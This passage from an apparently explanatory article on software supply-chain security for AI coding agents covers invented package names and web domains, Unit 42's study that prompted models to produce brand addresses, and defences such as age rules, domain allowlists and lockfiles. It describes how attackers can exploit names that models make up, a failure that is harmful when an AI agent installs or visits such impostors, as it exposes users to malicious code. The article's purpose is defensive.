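Package age may be the most practical of these details to check. A rule against packages less than seven months old would have stopped all 25 newly registered names on the day Churilov checked them. The rule would also catch genuine new packages, so those it flags should go to human review instead of being permanently blocked.

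Web domains have the same problem. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, prompted two small models from 2025 for web addresses connected with 913 well-known brands. Of 2.1 million addresses, 0.61% led to sites that security systems had already classed as malicious, and 37% led to no site. The prompts were designed to make the models invent addresses, so the results are weak evidence about ordinary use.

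Unit 42 says that these dead addresses contain about 250,000 unregistered domains, but in its own breakdown only about 87,630 of the addresses had an unregistered main domain. The individual cases are more convincing. In several, somebody registered an invented domain weeks after the models had produced it and used it to imitate a postal service or another business. This shows that models and criminals can arrive at the same plausible name, but not that the criminals took the name from a model or that a model sent anyone to the site. In one case, the criminal had registered the domain 11 months before the models produced it.

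Unit 42 keeps a watchlist of invented domains and inspects any that someone registers. This can give a security team several weeks' notice, but it covers only the brands and models the team has tested. More simply, an agent's developer can limit the agent to approved domains, and Anthropic's fetch tool has a setting for this. A new domain then stays blocked even if it exists and no security system has classed it as malicious.

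### Lockfiles and checksums

A *lockfile* records the exact version of every package in a project, usually with a checksum for each file. The package manager creates the lockfile when someone first installs the packages. On later installs, it compares each download's checksum with the recorded one and stops if they differ.

An agent should let the package manager write the values in a lockfile instead of typing them itself. This avoids copying errors, which would add up over hundreds of checksums. For later installs, a developer can use a command such as `npm ci`, which stops if the lockfile doesn't match the project's list of packages.

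A lockfile can't show whether the right package was chosen in the first place. If an agent installs an impostor, the lockfile records the impostor's checksum, and every later install will accept the same file. The registry's entry therefore has to be compared with the task before the first install. Some scanners compare lockfiles with databases of known malicious packages, but a new package may not be listed yet. Neither of the two packages that Hillah and colleagues flagged was in such a database, although both may be harmless.

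For a single download, the checksum should come from the publisher's own page and pass a provenance check. A commit hash needs one more comparison, because a real hash can still point to the wrong code. Before the agent uses the hash, a program can look up the requested version label in the intended repository and check that it points to the same commit.
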